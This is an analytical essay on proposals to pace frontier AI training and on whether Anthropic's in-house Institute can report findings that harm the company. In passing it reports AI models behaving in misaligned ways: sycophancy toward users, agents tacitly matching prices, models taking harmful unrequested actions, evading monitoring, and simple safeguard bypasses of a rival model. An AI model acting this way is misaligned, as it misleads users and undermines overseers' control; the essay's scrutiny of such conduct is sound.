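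Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on loss still works when a lab learns to train equally good models with fewer chips. But labs can't directly compare their average loss per token if they split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one lab splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their average losses per token are then 0.92 and 0.67. A shared limit would need a common unit, such as loss per character on the same text.

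Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who like Pachocki had signed the July letter, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the proposal, but thought loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal capability score. GPT-4.5 scored 137 to o3's 149 but had a lower loss, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

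Labs could also easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss figure but not the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. They support limits on loss but consider other pacing proposals better.

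Kaplan's most worrying objection is that limiting pretraining would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could spend the time under a limit finding better training methods, so progress might jump once the limit was lifted.

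Kaplan proposed tracking three other things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would be harder to cheat, but it would also give labs more measurements to dispute. Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining and had suggested combining it with other measurements, so their positions are closer than they appear in the debate.

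The proposals answer the questions from June about triggers, endings and judges in different ways.

| Proposal | What triggers the limit | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett | a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | the developer meets safety thresholds | depends on the version, from the labs to a regulator |
| Pachocki | loss and other measures reach an agreed level | people get better at understanding and monitoring AI, to an agreed standard | labs, through an industry standard |
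| Amodei's waiting period | a lab trains a significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days pass | a government agency, which can extend it |
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | 14 days pass | Anthropic |

A waiting period is the easiest of these to check because it ends on a set date, but it ends even if no one has made the model safer. Pachocki's limit would last until safety research had made real progress, which could take years and would give labs a reason to declare success early.

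### Would rivals stop?

Goldstein considers China the greatest obstacle, and noted that the June report never mentioned it. China wants to close the gap with the United States, and he thinks it has shown interest in safeguards mostly to weaken the American lead. Anthropic has reinforced this rivalry by writing, in a paper on the US and China in 2028, that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". This gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that a pause would preserve the American lead.

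In reply, Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. These aims partly conflict, since China may want access to chips in return for accepting limits. But some small-scale cooperation has begun. Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, similar to the one the Institute asked about in its May agenda. The think tank IFP wants the American government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

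Others think Amodei's plan relies too heavily on democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* calls for a United Nations process and a body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit large training runs and dangerous research but leave people free to use current, safe AI. Their proposal would slow AI far more than Amodei's, but it would require trust or verification that neither country has today.

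### Would limits protect the leading firms?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants rules to hold back its competitors. Anthropic rejects the charge. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's November proposals had been received coolly outside the company. Rivals were more receptive to the September call. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed it within hours, as did Elon Musk, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

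Some of the proposed rules would protect Anthropic more than others. A waiting period would slow the leader most and let others catch up, because it applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A threshold that blocks more capable models could instead protect the leader by preventing a challenger from overtaking it. Audits and embedded evaluators would also favour Anthropic, which already has the staff and evaluators. Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt from all these rules.

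### Should Anthropic stop anyway?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, waiting 14 days at each one would delay that by at most 84 days. He acknowledges that even this estimate is generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits.

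Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the commitment, and Kaplan said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", Nolan reports. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe in safe AI is weaker than that commitment, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

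Amodei argues that a careful company does more good by continuing to develop AI than by stopping. It can develop safety methods that others copy and attract researchers who want to work responsibly, which pushes competitors to improve. He acknowledges that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A unilateral stop might therefore slow the field as well as change who leads, because rivals would feel less pressure to move fast. The shock might also persuade governments to act. But stopping might leave the decisions to companies that care less about safety. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger.

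Anthropic's voluntary steps show that a lab can slow down somewhat without waiting for an agreement. Amodei considers six weeks a long delay in such a close race, but it is far from the full stop that Häggström wants.

### The promised conversations

In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that over the coming months they would bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies to discuss recursive self-improvement and ways to coordinate, and promised to publish the results. It is unclear whether the Institute has held these discussions. Clark's interviews and Amodei's essays don't fulfil the promise, since they present Anthropic's own views.

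The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan comes closer, because two rival labs disclosed sensitive data and openly discussed how to set a limit. But policymakers and civil society took no part, and the discussion was mainly about what to measure. Favaro and Clark had particularly wanted to hear from people outside the labs on the political question of who should decide when a pause begins and ends.

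## Can a company's institute report what harms the company?

Anthropic pays the Institute's staff, owns most of the data they study, supplies their computing power and publishes their results on its own website. The Institute can report something unwelcome about Anthropic because Anthropic lets it.

Its findings may still be true, and outsiders can check a published study for errors, but they can't tell whether managers shelved another study or a researcher dropped an awkward question before starting.

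### Clark's answers at the launch

In March, Field asked Clark whether Anthropic worried about paying for long-term research when the Pentagon dispute was likely to reduce its income. Clark said he had "no concerns", and he has been right about the money so far. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share offering and the private sale alongside it.

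If the Institute's 30 founding staff all earned what Anthropic offers its analysts, their salaries would total about $10 million a year. Anthropic took in that much roughly every 75 minutes over the summer. Computing and a larger staff would raise the cost, but Anthropic still seems unlikely to close the Institute to save money. It would be more likely to cut the Institute because of something it had published, and Anthropic has announced no rule that would protect the Institute's budget from this.

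Clark also said that Anthropic saw its safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center", because it helps businesses trust the company. This gives Anthropic a reason to fund the Institute and some reason to be candid, since customers would soon ignore researchers who only had good news. But the incentive is weaker for more damaging findings. Anthropic loses few sales by admitting that Claude flatters people who ask about their relationships, and the admission makes its next report more believable. A finding that drove away large customers would probably lose more revenue than the added trust earned back. A company that cared only about profit would therefore publish mildly embarrassing findings and withhold the most damaging ones, and outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from honesty.

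Clark expected no conflicts over computing power, even though Anthropic allocates it week by week. Much of the Institute's work needs little computing by a lab's standards. Having Claude read a few hundred thousand conversations takes far less than training a model, though searching open-source software for flaws takes more than reading conversations. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much computing the Institute gets or whether it has ever turned down a request. But it does treat computing as scarce. According to Vonk, the prospectus lists a shortage of it as the second risk, after misbehaving models. Weekly allocation is also a poor fit for research that has to run for half a year.

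Field asked Clark what would happen if the Institute's results made Anthropic look bad. Clark replied that the founders had "similar values" about disclosure, and that he and Dario Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency mattered even if it brought bad publicity.

The founders' values matter more since the share sale. Anthropic gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Vonk notes that this extra power passes to ordinary shareholders only when fewer than three founders remain in that company. Outside investors therefore can't vote to silence the Institute. The founders still could, and Clark is one of them, so he helps control Anthropic, the company his staff study.

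Clark's own fortune also depends on the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Clark would still keep about $3 billion, based on Forbes's September estimate.

The founders believe in disclosure, yet Anthropic has already removed evidence from METR's assessment. Keeping trade secrets from competitors was a serious reason to do so, but a company can find a serious reason to withhold almost anything important.

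### What public benefit status requires

The duty to weigh a public purpose alongside profit is a weak safeguard, as Anthropic itself has explained. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the main mechanisms of accountability "push directors to prioritize the financial interests of stockholders". A user harmed by Claude could not sue to enforce the public purpose, nor could a researcher whose study was blocked by managers.

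Public benefit status does give directors more freedom. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this to Ortutay with Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run it, his offer was so high that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. A public benefit charter is an attempt to avoid that problem. By the same logic, Anthropic's directors could defend publishing a study that reduced sales, but they could equally defend withholding it, for instance by arguing that humanity benefits when a careful company has the money to stay at the frontier.

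Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come if the public benefit "becomes costly". It hasn't yet cost Anthropic much with investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's status might lead some investors to discount the stock, but Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it first proposed.

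### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Trust to strengthen this structure. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls it the company's main innovation on the usual public benefit form. The Trust holds one special share that pays nothing but lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. According to Zinner, the trustees choose new members by majority vote and serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

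*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees as of October: Stubbs; Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat was empty.

The Trust helped write the Institute's research agenda. In that agenda, Anthropic said it expected the Institute's work to become an important input to the Trust's work. This could protect the Institute, because the trustees know which questions it set out to answer and can ask what happened to a study that never appeared. They don't seem to have the power to order its publication, but they could replace directors who had helped to hide it.

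The arrangement is also somewhat circular, because the trustees are supposed to watch over the company but rely partly on its employees to tell them what it is doing. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic wrote that he would also "lend his insight to our economic research". That should improve the research, but he may later have to judge work he helped with.

Directors chosen by the Trust have not always held a majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) explains that the director Jay Kreps resigned in May and that the Trust had not filled his seat by 7 October. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the Trust. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided the matter if the Trust's directors had voted against the other three.

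The agreement that governs the Trust was also still secret in October, and loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Later that month, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

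Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust on 21 January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. But any trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to antagonise its managers. A rule making trustees wait a couple of years before joining the company would largely remove this worry.

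### The Public Benefit Report

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of what the company says will be annual assessments of how well it serves its charter. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that Anthropic has made significant progress, "but I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic assesses itself over about twelve pages. The Trust's closing comments take up about two more and are the only part of the report that comes from a body with any power over the company.

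Anthropic also chose the standard. The web page for the report, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, sets out five pillars, each of which describes a world that the company wants:

- the technical problems of AI safety are solved
- AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law
- AI strengthens democracy and global stability
- AI expands prosperity and human flourishing
- everyone shares AI's benefits

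Few people would object to these goals, but they are so broad that almost any good work counts as progress. The third, which includes democracies holding the lead in AI, also overlaps with what Anthropic lobbies for. None of the five is about whether Anthropic tells the truth about itself.

The foreword shows how unfavorable findings can be left out when the rest of the company uses the Institute's work. Amodei writes that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws before attackers could exploit them. She doesn't say how many were repaired, though the Frontier Red Team's main lesson this year was that repairs lag far behind. She also draws on the interviews with 81,000 users, including a lawyer in India who had begun to read *Hamlet*. These stories are genuine, but they are positive ones from a study that also recorded plenty of fears.

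### Who controls the Public Benefit Fund?

On 18 October, eight days before it publicly filed to sell shares, Anthropic announced a fund for charitable work. It would put 5% of its shares into the fund at the start, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Vonk reports that the prospectus lists the fund as holding 6.5% of all stock but having no vote. At the press's $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic, that stake is worth almost $100 billion on paper.

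The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it allows more kinds of giving, including direct payments to groups of people. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's board presumably has final control, since an owner normally controls such a company. Kahn notes that the fund is separate from the Trust, although the Trust elects most of that board.

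The fund probably doesn't pay for the Institute. Anthropic said that work with both public benefit and "for-profit value", such as research on AI safety, stays inside the company. The Institute fits that description, since Clark called such research a profit centre. Anthropic also mentioned the $200 million it had already committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, and said the fund might go further.

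The fund could easily make the Institute more secure. A thousandth of the fund's shares would cover about ten years of salaries for 30 people. An endowment like that would protect the Institute if Anthropic had a bad quarter, but it would make the Institute more independent only if people outside Anthropic's management controlled it. Its value would also rise and fall with Anthropic's share price unless the Institute sold the stock.

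### What happened at Google and OpenAI

Other technology companies have set up teams to study their own products. The best-known failure was at Google in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said she would plan her departure if Google didn't meet them. Google said it was accepting her resignation immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI division, said the paper had ignored relevant research, including work on making the models more efficient. In February 2021 Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

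The dispute over Gebru's paper was part of a wider change, which Reuters described in December 2020 in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*. Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and in at least three cases had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively, so the pressure also reached less well-known researchers. Gebru's paper still appeared in March 2021, with help from co-authors at the University of Washington who didn't work for Google.

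The case at OpenAI is closer to the Institute's work. In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025), Wired reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, who wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Some people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's harm to the economy. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a memo that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects. That sounds sensible, and it is similar to the Institute's stated aim to "understand and shape" AI's consequences. But a team responsible for solutions may start to avoid problems it doesn't know how to solve.

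No comparable account of the Institute has come out, but nine months is a short time. At or soon after the launch, Anthropic hired three economists and social scientists who were on leave from universities or had strong outside reputations. They would be missed if they quit in protest, which gives them some leverage.

A more junior researcher would have less. Anthropic lists several ways for staff to raise concerns, with protection from retaliation, but its anonymous channel is for breaches of the company's safety policy, so a blocked paper on wages probably wouldn't qualify. According to a summary of *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic also once put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed down only after people criticised OpenAI for the same practice.

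### How funding shapes findings

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) compared 106 reviews. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful in 94% of their reviews, compared with 13% for other authors.

The effect is usually smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference, so the bias probably came from factors such as the choice of question, the comparison treatment or the results companies chose to publish.

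*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) shows how much can depend on that last decision. It examines the records of 74 trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and the companies published 37 of them. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, the companies published only 14, and 11 of those were written up as if they had succeeded. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the agency had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

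The Institute differs from a drug company's research department because Anthropic can benefit from alarming results as well as reassuring ones. Customers who read that Claude is powerful enough to be dangerous also learn that it is powerful. Any bias in the Institute's work would therefore probably exaggerate what AI can do and play down how often it disappoints people. Some of the best-known evidence that AI can disappoint came from METR rather than an AI lab, in a trial where experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI.

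### What the Institute has published since March

The Institute and its teams have published a lot that could make Anthropic look bad, but most of it has also been useful to the company.

| Finding | Why it is awkward | How it also helps Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships | it shows a fault in the product | the newer model halved the rate |
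| Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires at Anthropic | it supports fears about jobs | it advertises how much work agents can do |
| Young users felt less competent after six months | Claude may be weakening their skills | most people interviewed about skills said they had gained or improved one |
| Maintainers had repaired only one in eight reported flaws | AI is creating work faster than people can do it | it shows how well Claude finds flaws |
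| Claude agents running rival shops matched prices without communicating | businesses that use such agents could face legal trouble | very little |
| Simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a Chinese rival | not awkward | it makes a free competitor look dangerous |

Anthropic has also published opinion surveys with findings that are awkward for the company. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% of nearly 52,000 Americans feared AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state, and that 56% feared becoming mentally dependent on AI. When the company's researchers overstated a result or mislabelled a graph, they corrected the error within days.

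The price-matching result is the best sign of candour in the table, since Anthropic seems to have gained nothing from it except a reputation for honesty. But no publication since March seems to have harmed the company much. A seriously damaging study might show that businesses get no return on what they pay for Claude, that a free model does their work equally well, or that Claude harms its heaviest users more than ChatGPT harms its own. There may be no such results to publish, or the Institute may not have looked for them. Its agenda contains no question that compares Claude with its rivals.

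In May Anthropic wrote that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and gave the team's analysis of cyber threats, which fed into Project Glasswing, as an example. That remains the strongest example of the Institute changing what Anthropic does. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, its best model, and gave up sales. Vonk reports that the founders cite that decision in their letter to investors as evidence that they will move slowly when safety requires it. However, Anthropic would probably have done the same without the Institute, because the Frontier Red Team had been testing models before releases long before it joined the Institute, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview less than four weeks after the Institute's launch.

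The research on sycophancy led to new training data, although nobody knows how much of the improvement came from that data. Anthropic's recent steps to slow its own development also fit the Institute's warnings, but Amodei attributed them mainly to the speed of recent progress and an incident at OpenAI. There is no public case of managers giving way after the Institute objected to something they wanted to do.

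### Was the June warning an advertisement?

Critics distrust Favaro and Clark's June report most. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* pointed out that every figure in the report came from inside the company and that nobody independent had audited them, and argued that the report doubled as marketing for how fast Anthropic can make Claude build Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch" because it showed faster coding directed by people, not a system that improves itself. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubted its figures, said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

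The dates look bad at first.

| 2026 | The share sale | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | | the Institute promises details of how AI has sped up Anthropic's work |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft registration | |
| 4 June | | Favaro and Clark's report |
| 16 October | | study of hiring at Anthropic |
| 26 October | Anthropic files publicly | |
| 10 November | it begins presenting the offering to investors | |
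| 19 November | trading begins | |
| 2 December | | study of users' wellbeing |

Anthropic announced the confidential submission publicly, so readers of the June report knew that a share sale might follow. But the Institute had promised this material 25 days earlier, and a draft registration takes months to prepare, so work on both the report and the registration had almost certainly begun before either appeared. Investors could not buy shares in the offering for another five and a half months. If Anthropic had wanted excitement about the report to raise the share price, it would have done better to wait until 10 November, when it launched its roadshow, according to its *Announcements* page.

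The timing of other publications doesn't fit a pattern of protecting the sale. The wellbeing study, which reported bad news about young users, came out 13 days after trading began, but a deliberate delay seems unlikely because the researchers had repeated their survey only in September. The study of junior hiring, which was equally awkward for the company, appeared ten days before the public filing.

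By Mowshowitz's reading, the filing puts "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, at the core of Anthropic's business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Yet it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones. So Anthropic told investors at length about the acceleration that Favaro and Clark had described, but much less about their fear that people might lose control. If the company had written the June warning to sell shares, it would probably have repeated the warning in the filing.

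That suggests a weaker charge than the one critics made. The evidence that Claude speeds up research helped the share sale, whether or not that was intended. The call for a way to slow down mostly did not help it, and Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Yet within two weeks of the first day of trading, Anthropic had delayed its next model by at least six weeks, which is hard to explain as advertising.

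Unlike the Institute's reports, the filing comes with a strong legal incentive to include bad news, because companies can be sued over a misleading prospectus. The first risk Anthropic lists, according to Vonk, is that its models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and may do so again, even taking harmful actions that nobody requested. Anthropic must now also report to shareholders every quarter, which will force it to disclose more about its business but may also make managers warier of a study that could move the share price.

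### What outsiders could check

Independent evaluators can examine evidence that readers can't see, as METR did in the autumn. They are most useful when they can publish conclusions the company dislikes, which METR could do despite the redactions. The three outside groups that studied Claude's conversations chose their own questions, which matters because bias in the choice of questions is easy to miss.

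Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. In September, Anthropic announced on its *News* page that the consulting firm Accenture would work on embedded evaluation, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Two weeks later, Anthropic listed Accenture among the companies whose engineers it is training to use Claude for business customers. Accenture may do the evaluation well, but it makes money by installing Claude, so it shares some of Anthropic's reasons to hope the results are good.

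None of this would reveal a study that the Institute finished but never published. Turner and colleagues could find the missing antidepressant trials only because a government agency had a list of all of them. Nobody outside Anthropic has such a list for the Institute. Suppose the Institute completed ten flattering studies and ten unflattering ones, then published all the flattering ones and six of the unflattering ones. It would look frank, because more than a third of its published studies would be unflattering, even though it had withheld four others.

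Anthropic already publishes hashes for software flaws, and the Institute could do the same for its research plans. It would publish a hash when each study starts and the plan itself when the study ends. Outsiders could then count the plans that never led to a paper and ask why. Some would have harmless explanations, such as bad data or a researcher who left. The company could still avoid registering a study it expected to go badly, but it would have to decide that before seeing the results, which is much harder than deciding afterwards.
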